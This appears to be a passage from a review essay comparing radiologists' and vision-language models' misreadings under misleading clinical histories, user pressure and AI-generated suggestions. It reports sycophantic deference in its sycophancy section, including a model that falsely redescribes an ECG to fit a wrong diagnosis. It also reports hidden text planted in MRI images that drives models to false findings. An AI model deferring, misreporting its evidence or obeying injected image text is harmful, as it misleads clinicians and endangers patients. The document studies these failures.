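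| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and its own text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| X-ray with text from a patient with the opposite label | 18% | 17% |
| Text with an X-ray from a patient with the opposite label | 82% | 82% |

The last two rows both show that GPT-5 followed the text in about 82% of cases where the text and the X-ray disagreed. The rows differ only in scoring. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped the text, they counted the X-ray's label as correct, and when they swapped the X-ray, they counted the text's label as correct. This is why changing the text appears to ruin accuracy, while changing the image appears to have little effect.

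The paper also reports a 62% flip rate for GPT-5, defined as the share of correct answers that became wrong after the text swap. This can't be right as defined, because for accuracy to fall from 83% to 18%, at least 78% of the correct answers must have flipped. The accuracy figures are safer to cite.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five invented old reports to the prompt. Four described scans of other parts of the body, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, and one described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. With all five, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, but GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. The leading models evidently distinguished the text about the current examination from the old reports. They may not have relied on the image, though, because the current text was still in the prompt and GPT-5 could do just as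 well from the text alone.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues had already found a similar reliance on text in six open models, for eye scans as well as chest X-rays (*On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, 2025). Swapping the text also left the models overconfident, so doctors could not rely on low confidence scores to spot a conflict between the text and the image.

### When following the text is reasonable

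Restrepo and colleagues treat the X-ray as the standard of truth, as radiologists usually do. But nobody told the models that the text might belong to another patient, and GPT-5 answered much more accurately from the text than from the X-ray.

Suppose a reader knows only that the text is right 83% of the time and that their own reading of the X-ray is right 67% of the time. The odds of being right are 83/17, or 4.9, for the text and 67/33, or 2.0, for the X-ray reading. If the two sources err independently, the text is right in 71% of disagreements (4.9 / (4.9 + 2.0)). The reader should therefore always follow the text. Doing so would give scores of 83% with the correct text and 17% with swapped text, close to GPT-5's 83% and 18%.

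By this reasoning, GPT-5's collapse happened mostly because it read X-rays poorly, not because it failed to weigh the evidence. But the calculation treats every X-ray as equally convincing. Some of the 1,000 were presumably decisive, and a good reader would overrule the text on those. The labels are also biased towards the text, because software extracted them from the original reports. The radiologist who prepared MC-CXR from the same database rejected 26 of 240 such labels (11%) after looking at the X-rays.

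In MC-CXR, the models were right on average on 24% of X-rays without a preliminary note, 66% with a correct note and 9% with a misleading one. At those rates, supplying notes would improve accuracy if more than about a quarter of them were correct. A model meant to give the best answer from all the available information should therefore usually follow the notes.

The models were right only 66% of the time when the note was correct, whereas copying the note would have been right every time. If a department wants the model to check the note, following a wrong note is a failure, because the model repeats the mistake it was supposed to catch. Following an old report is harder to justify, whether or not the model is meant to check the note, because the disease may have appeared or cleared up since.

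To count a model's switch to the suggested finding as a clear error, a tester would need images that radiologists find decisive and that the model reads correctly every time without the misleading text, even when the question is reworded. The prompt should also state where the text came from and that it may be wrong.

### What correct history adds

Withholding all text from the model would prevent these errors, but it would also remove useful information. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a diagnosis from each of 180 images, with and without the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The added information raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% but also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The share of responses describing findings that weren't in the image fell from 81% to 67%. The models dated from early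 2025 or before.

*A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* reports a larger gain. Adding a brief history raised DeepSeek's accuracy on 138 visual cases in internal medicine from 30% to 75%.

MC-CXR also found that the patient's real request raised the models' average accuracy from 24% to 30%, and that a real earlier report raised it to 33%. Yet the same texts turned wrong about three in ten of the answers that had been correct without them, so they must have corrected more answers than they made wrong. The switch-to-wrong rate counts only answers that became wrong, so testers who report it should also report how many wrong answers became right.

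These gains do not necessarily mean that the models read the images better. Von der Stück and colleagues reviewed the responses and found that models often justified a diagnosis by citing the symptoms, without mentioning any specific feature of the image. As with radiologists, the diagnostic information in the history may explain the gain by itself. Testing models on the text alone helps to separate this effect from better image reading. In Restrepo and colleagues' test, for instance, GPT-5 did no better with the text and X-ray together than with the text alone.

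### Deferring to a confident user

Misleading text can also come from the person asking the question. A model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the evidence is usually called sycophancy. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images, with 90 prompts in which a patient, medical student or physician proposed a wrong diagnosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong answer 46% of the time and GPT-4.1 59% of the time.

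These figures include wrong answers that the model would have given anyway, so they are not switch-to-wrong rates. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 34% of the questions when the user offered no opinion. If it had spread those errors evenly over three wrong options, about 11% of its answers would have matched the user's wrong answer by chance. Yuan and colleagues also kept only prompts that had swayed models in trials.

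Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, measured how often 16 models changed initially correct answers under pressure. The average was 55%. But the researchers built the test from questions on which models had already yielded to pressure, so this figure does not show how often it would happen in a department's ordinary use. Models specialised for medicine changed 71% of their correct answers and commercial models 44%, so medical training alone does not seem to protect against pressure.

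A model that rarely invents findings can still give in to misleading text. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, told six small models that a senior radiologist disagreed with them, that a panel of five radiologists had reached a different conclusion, or that official guidelines supported another answer. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated least by their measure, yet it never kept a correct answer through all three kinds of pressure. With only six models, the apparent trade-off between hallucinating and giving in to pressure could be a coincidence.

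Felizzi and colleagues tested larger models. When they showed a leading model the real image and told it that three specialists had agreed on a different answer, it changed 94% of its answers, always to the specialists' choice. With a blank picture instead, it changed 98%, so seeing the image made little difference. A second model changed only 34% of its answers on a subset of the questions, which suggests that such deference is not inevitable.

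A doctor who heard that three specialists disagreed would also have reason to think again. The first model's behavior is harder to defend in the test where the researchers only asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. It changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image, although it had received no new information.

The model's description of the image could change along with its answer. On one electrocardiogram, it correctly reported that part of the trace was raised and diagnosed a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart. After the researchers claimed that specialists thought the attack affected the back wall, the model described the same part of the trace as lowered. A doctor who asked it to explain its new answer would therefore have received a false description that matched the wrong diagnosis.

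### Text printed inside the image

Words in an image can mislead a model even when the prompt contains no misleading text. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. Without added text, the models' median specificity was 59%. When the researchers placed visible radiology report text in the images, specificity fell to zero for every model, so each one reported a tumour in every study that had none.

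The researchers also added text that human reviewers could not see. With this hidden text, the median false-positive rate was 84%, and median accuracy fell from 69% to 43%. Someone could use hidden text to manipulate a model deliberately, and a radiologist looking at the same image would not see it. Visible text could mislead a model by accident, for example if a doctor uploaded a screenshot that included part of another patient's report.

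The printed reports seem to have steered the models much more than the arrows in MC-CXR did. But Akbasli and colleagues offered only two answers, so a model that switched from "no tumour" could only switch to "tumour". A test with more answers would show whether printed words draw models to a particular disease as strongly as words in the prompt do.

### Whether instructions help

Telling a model to put the image first did not help in Restrepo and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.5, but a more specific instruction to prefer the image when the context disagreed with it did help. On the 73 X-rays that GPT-5.5 had originally read correctly, this instruction reduced the share of answers that switched from 55% to 37% with misleading earlier reports, and from 77% to 41% with misleading notes.

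Xu and colleagues instructed models to list the objective findings, leaving out opinions and pressure, before answering. With this prompt, GPT-4o resisted pressure in 69% of cases, compared with 27% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning alone. MedDR, a medical model, did worse with the new prompt than with step-by-step reasoning (35% against 56%). Akbasli and colleagues found that defensive prompts only partly protected models against hidden text. The prompts lowered the median false-positive rate from 84% to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every study without one.

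Lee and colleagues did not rerun the true contexts with their successful instruction, so it is unclear whether the instruction made GPT-5.5 spot conflicts or merely ignore the text. If the model ignored the text, it would also lose the benefit of a correct history. The hints about unusual anatomy similarly worsened performance on ordinary images. A department that wants to use such an instruction should test it with both correct and misleading requests and reports, in roughly the proportions found in its own records.

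## Judging whether the human and the machine failures are alike

Radiologists and vision-language models both give the usual answer to some unusual images, and misleading clinical histories sway both. If the causes are also alike, remedies that help radiologists are worth trying on models, and decades of reader studies can help predict where models will fail. Otherwise, a remedy that works on one may do nothing for the other.

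### Three possible answers

The simplest answer is that both let a prior overrule visible evidence. The best argument for it is that people and models seem to weigh evidence in similar ways. When experimenters degrade what people see, people may come to rely more on another sense. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models, with noise added to the text and blur to the image. As one source became less reliable, the models moved towards the answer that the other supported. The paper explains this with a rule in which a model starts from its prior and adds the evidence from each source, multiplied by a fixed bias:

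log odds of an answer = prior log odds + text bias × text evidence + image bias × image evidence

In the earlier example of a routine check, the patient has a 2% chance of disease and the image shows a decisive sign. The prior log odds are −3.9 and the sign adds 6.9, which gives a 95% chance of disease. If the image bias is 0.5 instead of 1, the sign adds only about 3.5 and the chance falls to 39%. A reader who reports disease only when it is more likely than not would write "normal". On this view, a radiologist and a model that misread the same decisive sign have both given the image too little weight.

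Another answer is that the outputs look alike but the causes differ. Radiologists leave much of the image unexamined, whereas a model's encoder processes all of it. Models also fail in ways that radiologists don't, such as describing an X-ray that nobody attached. Radiologists in the missing-clavicle study were asked only a general question, whereas models miscounted fingers even when asked directly how many there were. If radiologists mostly fail to attend to the evidence and models mostly fail to use it, a checklist that directs radiologists' attention has no obvious counterpart for a model.

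The remaining answer is that much of the machine failure comes from how researchers design the tests. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) sets out requirements for a fair question about an unusual image. The image must clearly support a single answer, the wording must not hint at an anomaly, and no option may be obviously implausible. Medical tests often don't meet these requirements. Physicians still saw a finding in many of Gurram's erased images, and models did poorly even on the unaltered slices in Sun and colleagues' tumour test. Many of the errors in both tests may therefore have had nothing to do with expectation.

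### Where radiologists' eyes went

Eye-tracking can show whether a radiologist looked at an abnormality that they missed. In Kundel, Nodine and Carmody's study of lung nodules, readers had looked at the nodule in about 70% of misses, and Wu and Wolfe note that several other studies found similar proportions.

The gorilla study is the clearest example of looking without recognising. The 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five CT slices that contained it. Their eyes rested on the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds, slightly longer than one normal fixation. Wu and Wolfe think most of these misses were recognition errors, because a radiologist searching for small, round, white nodules directs attention towards those features, which a gorilla lacks. They consider it very unlikely that radiologists noticed the gorilla and decided not to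 report it.

Radiologists who miss a second abnormality after finding a first have often looked at it. When Berbaum and colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read chest X-rays, 35% of these misses were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. Very few were search errors, which counts against the original theory that radiologists stop searching too soon. The result also fits the later finding that a first abnormality raises the threshold for reporting others. But the pattern depends on the task. For some abdominal examinations, these misses tended to be search errors. When people without medical training searched for faint letters, search errors were the largest group, at 38%.

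People can also pick up evidence that they can't turn into a finding. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for as little as a quarter of a second. The radiologists could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but they did no better than guessing when they tried to mark the suspicious spot. They even beat chance when they saw only the breast opposite the cancer, which had no visible lesion, so something in the texture of the tissue had affected their judgment.

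In these studies, whether a lesion counts as "looked at" depends on how large an area researchers assume the eye takes in at each pause. Assuming a larger area reclassifies some search errors as recognition errors. Gaze records can also show at which stage a miss occurred, but not why. Expectation can steer the eyes away from a lesion, tune attention to the wrong features, or raise the threshold for reporting something the radiologist has examined at length. A radiologist may also look at a lesion for a long time without reporting it because it is ambiguous or because they lack the relevant knowledge.

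### Evidence that models encode but don't use

The nearest equivalent to eye-tracking for models is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal numbers. If a probe detects a lesion from those numbers but the model outputs "absent", the model has encoded the evidence without using it.

Gurram trained probes to distinguish images with an erased lesion from images in which the same software had edited a ring of tissue around an intact one. The best probe on an early version of MedScope-4B, the model trained on edited images, had an area under the curve of 0.85 with an unfamiliar editing tool, compared with 0.82 for the model's own answers. Gurram had decided in advance that only a difference of at least 0.05 would count, so the difference of 0.03 meant that the answers used nearly all the information the probe could detect. This version also missed 20% of the lesions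 in unedited images. Gurram concludes that its remaining weakness is perception, meaning that its internal states don't separate those cases well enough.

But the result was different for Qwen3.5-4B, the general-purpose model from which Gurram made MedScope-4B. Its internal states separated the two kinds of image almost as well as the trained model's did. Yet when lesions were erased with the main editing tool, it answered "absent" only 2 percentage points more often than when they were intact. A simple rule applied to its internal states would have produced a difference of at least 55 points. Qwen3.5-4B had encoded the evidence, but its answers barely reflected it, and training on edited images closed most of that gap. Gurram could not determine which description fits the leading commercial models, because the probes covered only these small open ones.

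Research on everyday photographs suggests that when models make errors, they have often encoded the evidence for the right answer but not used it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. They translated the models' internal representation of each part of the image into words, layer by layer, and checked whether the correct word ("red") ranked above its competitors ("green", "blue"). Both models receive the image before the question, so the image representations can't draw on the question, and any evidence in them must have come from the image. By this measure, the models had encoded the evidence in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's.

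Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated the minimum share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. Suppose a probe finds no evidence in 16 of 100 errors. The researchers then blur the object in all 100 images, and the probe finds no evidence in 70. If it detects missing evidence only about 70% of the time, the true number of errors without evidence could be as high as 16 / 0.70, or about 23. That leaves at least 77 with encoded evidence. The actual minimums were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61% for Qwen.

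A probe's success doesn't prove that the model could have used the same information. Veikherman and colleagues therefore increased the models' attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, so at least some of the unused evidence was usable. Failing to use such evidence is the closest machine parallel to a radiologist looking at a nodule without recognising it. However, the photographs showed ordinary objects, both models are small and old, and the study counted all errors, including those that didn't match the usual answer.

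Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs that a model is answering as though it had no image when it has one. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They then compared pairs of answers to slightly reworded questions about the same image, where only one answer was mirage-like. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, simple probes identified the mirage-like answer 72–75% of the time in two open models, compared with 59–62% for a classifier that used only the wording of the answers.

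A probe that compared the model's internal state with and without the image reached 96–97%, but the label came from that same comparison, so the high score is less impressive than it seems. The label is also only a proxy for whether the model ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the image encoder, which was inevitable for the paired questions because both questions in a pair came with the same image.

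Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models produce mirage-like answers in two ways. Sometimes the question gives the answer away and the model ignores the image. At other times the question gives little help, and the model behaves as if it had seen an image that isn't there. The VQA-RAD results suggest the second, because the text of the questions made the smaller model less confident of the correct answer on average. If so, better-written questions would remove only some mirage-like answers, which counts against blaming the tests for all of them. The researchers call the distinction a hypothesis, and their evidence is correlational.

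### When the image wins

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) traced the competition between prior and image through models' layers, the successive steps that turn an input into an answer. The test pictures showed objects in the wrong colour or size. The usual answer was stronger in the early layers, and the balance shifted towards the image in the middle and later ones. By adjusting the models' internal numbers, the researchers changed 99% of colour answers from the usual colour to the visible one.

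Models can follow the image even when the question calls for prior knowledge. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five open models 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The models were right at least 86% of the time when asked what colour the object was "here", but only 18–56% of the time when asked what colour it "usually" is, because they tended to give the colour in the picture. They answered the "usually" question correctly more than 90% of the time without a conflicting picture, so they had learned the usual colours.

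Lietzow and colleagues traced the usual-colour answers to 2.5–4.8% of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. Switching these heads off changed 68–96% of the usual-colour answers to the visible colour, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. These models followed the image by default and relied on these heads to give the usual answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), Ortu, Jin and colleagues also steered a model towards stored knowledge or the image by intervening in particular heads.

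This suggests that priors do not always override visual evidence, probably because colour covers most of an object and is easier to detect than other features. *CounterCount* (2026) altered the number of an object's parts and tested 16 models. Their accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, and most errors gave the usual number. People remained almost perfectly accurate. If priors override visual evidence mainly when it is hard to extract, radiology is closer to counting than to naming colours, because the deciding evidence is often a small or faint detail.

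Models can struggle even to name colours. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026), three models shown objects in grey named the visible colour correctly only 15–23% of the time. According to the paper, a final answer is a poor measure of what a model has detected because it mixes visible evidence with object recognition, priors and formatting.

The timing of recognition may matter too. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B text that contradicted what it had learned about famous people, buildings and artworks. When the prompt named a building, the model ignored the text and gave the country it had learned in 2% of cases. When the prompt showed a picture of the building instead, it did so in 83%. The paper proposes that the model identifies things in pictures at a later layer, too late for the text to suppress the stored answer. The effect was much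 smaller for most other questions and absent for some. The study also tested a conflict between memory and text, so it offers only indirect evidence about models that misread X-rays.

The rule for weighing evidence has had mixed success as well. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) used a similar calculation to predict models' answers about colours. For objects with no usual colour, where a prior can't matter, the predicted probabilities were wrong by up to 32 percentage points. The error may only reflect a poor measure of the visual evidence. But without a better measure, it will be difficult to test whether models and people weigh that evidence alike.

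### Comparing radiologists and models row by row

The table gives one result for each kind of reader. Only one row comes from a study in which radiologists and models read the same cases.

| | Radiologists | Models | Same cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or change of purpose | 58% missed the absent clavicle at an annual physical, 17% when looking for cancer (Garzione) | General warnings did not close the gap on unusual anatomy, where accuracy averaged 28% (Mayer and colleagues) | No |
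| Experience or size | Experience did not predict which of 50 radiologists noticed a breast mass (Hults and colleagues) | Models with 2 to 235 billion parameters all kept the gap (Mayer and colleagues) | No |
| Time or reasoning | Many made errors after more than 38 seconds (Garzione) | GPT-5 scored 43–44% at every level of effort (Mayer and colleagues) | No |
| Fatigue | 20 radiologists read at or near the end of a working day (*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search*) | No counterpart | No |
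| Variation between readers | Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% (Lotfinia and colleagues) | Eight systems scored 50–73% (Lotfinia and colleagues) | Yes |
| Variation on repetition | Major disagreement with 32% of their own reports (Brady) | 3 of 60 answers changed (Felizzi and colleagues) | No |

Radiologists and models seem to differ most clearly in how they respond to warnings, but the warnings they received weren't equivalent. Radiologists looking for cancer had a reason to check the bones, while the models were told only that the case might be rare. Models can respond to warnings on easier material. In *CounterCount*, telling them that counts might be unusual made them rely more on the image, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that solved examples can help too. A warning may therefore fail on medical images because the model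 can't extract the evidence, not because warnings have no effect on it.

Training on relevant cases is closer to a radiologist's experience than model size, which is a poor substitute. This training roughly doubled the evidence gap of Gurram's model but also left it unable to find a pneumothorax. Radiologists face a similar trade-off, because learning which parts of an image to skip makes them occasionally miss an unexpected finding.

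A radiologist who takes longer can inspect new parts of the image, while a model that reasons for longer often works from the same encoded image. Tools that enlarge part of the image could change this. When Gurram removed MedScope-4B's zoom and contrast tools, its accuracy on images with a lesion fell by 5 points, but its evidence gap hardly changed (75 points against 76). The tools helped the model find real lesions but didn't make it better at reporting that an erased one was gone.

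The row on fatigue has no entry for models because a model with fixed weights starts each new conversation in the same state. So if radiologists make an error more often towards the end of a shift, models are unlikely to share its cause.

The figures on repetition measure different things. Brady's radiologists reread whole CT scans, while Felizzi and colleagues repeated multiple-choice questions at the model's most repeatable setting. Repetition makes a larger difference at more variable settings. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), taking eight answers instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15–22 percentage points. The paper concludes that the models had perceived the evidence but that priors suppressed it. The increase is weak support for that conclusion, because extra attempts also help a model that guesses. Random guessing among four options would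 produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts 90% of the time.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

At present, a shared prior describes the answers fairly well, since radiologists and models both drift towards what is usual or suggested. The causes seem to differ at least in part, because a radiologist can miss a finding by never looking at it, and a model can answer without an image. Test construction probably explains much of the failure on images with erased lesions, other than colonoscopy images, but it doesn't explain why models did so much worse than medical students on real unusual anatomy. These judgments rest mostly on comparisons between different images and different instructions. No published study appears to have given radiologists and models the same images, histories and instructions while varying all three.

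A study comparing radiologists' failures with those of AI models should start with unedited X-rays of real patients. Some would show an unusual but decisive feature, such as a missing clavicle, and others would be ordinary X-rays matched to them. A separate group of radiologists, reading blind, would first confirm that the feature is visible at the resolution the models receive. Each X-ray would come with no patient history, a history that fits the image or a misleading one. The radiologists and models being tested would receive a general request for a report, the same request with a warning about unusual anatomy, or a direct question about the structure. Both could answer "cannot tell".

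Each radiologist would see each X-ray only once, and would get the direct questions last because they give away what to look for. The models would receive every combination in a new conversation, several times over. Each answer has different predictions:

| Result | Answer it would support |
|---|---|
| A misleading history sways radiologists and models by similar amounts, and less so as the feature becomes clearer | Both let a prior overrule the evidence |
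| Warnings and direct questions correct most of the radiologists' errors but few of the models' | The causes differ |
| With real images, neutral wording and the option to decline, the models err little more often than the radiologists | The tests are largely to blame |

The unusual X-rays would have to be rare, or the radiologists would begin to expect them. Suppose each of 30 radiologists reads 60 X-rays with the general request, and only six are unusual, two with each history. That gives 60 readings of unusual X-rays per history, so a difference between two histories would have a margin of error of about 18 points, or more if some X-rays are much harder than others. The study could detect an effect as large as the 41-point difference in the missing-clavicle experiment, but could easily miss one of 10 points. Running the models more often wouldn't help, because there would still be too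 few readings by radiologists.

A method from research on everyday objects would make the experiment more informative. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) varies how much of an outline drawing is coloured in, from 0% to 100%, to find the point at which a person or a model says that the object "is" that colour. A radiology version could vary the contrast of a fracture to find the point at which each reader, human or machine, reports it. If a misleading clinical history moved that point, the size of the shift would measure how much extra evidence the reader needed to overcome it.

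*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* includes questions that replace the object's name with a phrase such as "target shapes", so that a model can't guess the answer from the name. Researchers could show a model an X-ray of a six-fingered hand and ask how many fingers it shows and, separately, how many marked shapes. If the model answers five fingers but six marked shapes, it got the right number from the image, and the word "fingers" changed its answer.

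Finally, the researchers should track the radiologists' eyes and probe at least one open model on the same X-rays. They could then check whether a misleading history mostly makes radiologists miss abnormalities they looked at and the model miss abnormalities it encoded, or whether it also changes where radiologists look. Outsiders can't probe commercial models, so the findings about causes would apply directly only to open ones.

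## Reading with a model's answer in view

When a model's output is on the screen, it shapes what the radiologist expects to find, as the scan request and earlier reports do. Radiologists show automation bias when they follow the output against their own evidence or without checking it.

A model's output probably affects radiologists differently depending on its form. A mark on the image draws their eyes to one place. In Berbaum and Caldwell's experiment with prompts that marked every lung nodule, radiologists became, if anything, stricter about reporting other abnormalities. A score, such as an 80% chance of cancer, works more like a clinical history because it changes how likely disease seems. A draft report can have the largest effect, since it may contain a conclusion about every part of the chest. If it includes "the bones are intact" when there is a fracture, the radiologist has to spot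 the fracture and delete a sentence that reads well. Fluent text may also inspire more trust than it deserves, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong output

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving radiologists output that the researchers know is wrong. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues did this with mammograms and computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers who saw its output reported cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group who read without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) describe this result in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Some of the gap may have come from differences in skill between the groups.

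Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast imaging, and showed them a suggestion for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

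| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions, which may have helped. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the correct ones raised it by about 20. A similar problem affects studies that count every answer matching a wrong suggestion as automation bias, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does with breast-imaging residents. Some residents would have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

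Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by having radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays first without AI output and then, in three later sessions, with output they believed came from AI. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers had chosen the output, which was wrong for 12 X-rays, with "normal" for four that showed cancer and "abnormal" for eight that did not. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had doubted the cover story.

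### Wrong "absent" and wrong "present"

A false "absent" from the model can lead a reader to miss disease, and a false "present" can cause a false alarm, so the table separates the two. It includes *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans.

| Wrong output | Readers' error | Error rate without the output | Error rate with it |
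|---|---|---|---|
| "Absent", mammograms (Alberdi and colleagues) | Missed the cancer | 54% | 79% |
| "Absent", chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | Recommended no CT for a cancer | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| "Present", chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | Recommended an unnecessary CT | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |
| "Present", brain scans, inexperienced readers | Suspected an aneurysm that wasn't there | 37% | 77% |
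| "Present", brain scans, moderately experienced readers | Suspected an aneurysm that wasn't there | 40% | 53% |
| "Present", brain scans, very experienced readers | Suspected an aneurysm that wasn't there | 37% | 37% |

The cancers missed in Bernstein and colleagues' study are among the best human examples of expectation-driven misreading. The same radiologists had recommended a CT for nearly all of them when reading alone, so the evidence was visible, and the only planned change was the model's output. Practice can't explain the result, because it should have improved the later readings. But five radiologists reading four cancers gave only 20 readings per session. The 2.7% is less than one reading in 20, so it must be an estimate from the researchers' statistical model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 16%.

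The false alarms are harder to interpret. The radiologists had already recommended a CT for about half of these eight cancer-free patients when reading alone. The X-rays may have looked suspicious, or the radiologists may have been cautious because the researchers had told them that the patients were smokers aged 55–75.

A model's wrong "absent" should in principle be harder to catch than a wrong "present", because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one place but has to search the whole image to confirm that nothing is there. In the experiment's two sessions without boxes on the image, wrong "absent" output raised the error rate by 24–30 percentage points and wrong "present" output by 29–35, but the experiment is too small to show whether one kind misleads readers more.

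Some deference to the output was reasonable. The output was "normal" for 4 of the 45 cancers (9%) and for 37 of the 45 X-rays without cancer (82%), so seeing "normal" should have divided the odds of cancer by about nine. If the radiologist and the system made independent errors, a radiologist who was 80% sure of a cancer from the image alone should have become about 30% sure. That is still above 10%, the threshold for recommending a CT if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the radiologist should have recommended one.

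### Pathologists and a model's own mistakes

When researchers plant errors, they decide how often and how badly the output is wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, instead used a working model and the errors it actually made. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate. In each round, the experts had a 10-second limit per image for half of the set.

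With the model's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But some decisions depend on whether an estimate is above or below a threshold. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and overestimating the percentage can lead a laboratory to run the test on an unsuitable sample and get a false negative.

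Of the 560 estimates made with the model, 67 crossed the 25% threshold to the model's side. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model made the estimates more accurate on average but did not clearly improve these decisions.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 estimates). The 560 include estimates for which the model was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate understates how often wrong output misled the experts when it could have. But some experts would have changed a right estimate to a wrong one on a second reading anyway. A control group that repeated the task without the model would have shown how many.

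Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common (19 with a time limit and 19 without), but the resulting estimates were less accurate, off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Experts also gave the model's estimate more weight when they were short of time.

### What draft reports have improved

Studies of draft reports have mostly found that radiologists work faster, with final reports that are as good or better:

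| Study | Time per examination | Quality of the final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: 11,980 X-rays in routine care | 189 to 160 seconds | No detectable change |
| Bai and colleagues: 296 patients, junior radiologists | 148 to 121 seconds | Mean quality score rose from 4.12 to 4.36 |
| Aidoc: over 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays | Not part of the reported result | Discrepancies fell from 4.4% to 2.4% on CT and from 4.8% to 3.3% on X-ray |

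None of these results shows how many errors in the drafts survived into the final reports.

The closest evidence on omissions carried over from AI drafts comes from *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). Other radiologists rated 800 final reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and omissions were no more common in those that had. A large increase in such omissions is therefore unlikely, but 400 reports in each group are too few to rule out a small one. If 5% of reports contained a serious error, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

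The radiologists in that study edited the drafts before signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, the changes amounted to 31% of the draft's words, and for other X-rays, 63%. Many of these changes may have concerned style rather than findings.

The same study tested whether drafts could identify patients with an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. The system missed nine of the 33 that radiologists had reported, most of them small or uncertain. The study treated the radiologists' final reports as correct, so a pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed would not have counted as an error. Any study that scores drafts against reports edited from those drafts has this problem.

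In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two junior radiologists report on each patient's X-ray, one with a draft from the model and one without. A senior radiologist then finalised the report for clinical use. In 54% of cases, most of an expert panel preferred the report written with a draft. They note that the model needs to improve at recognising subtle findings such as fractures. An average quality score could rise even if the junior radiologists failed to correct a few drafts that wrongly described bones as intact.

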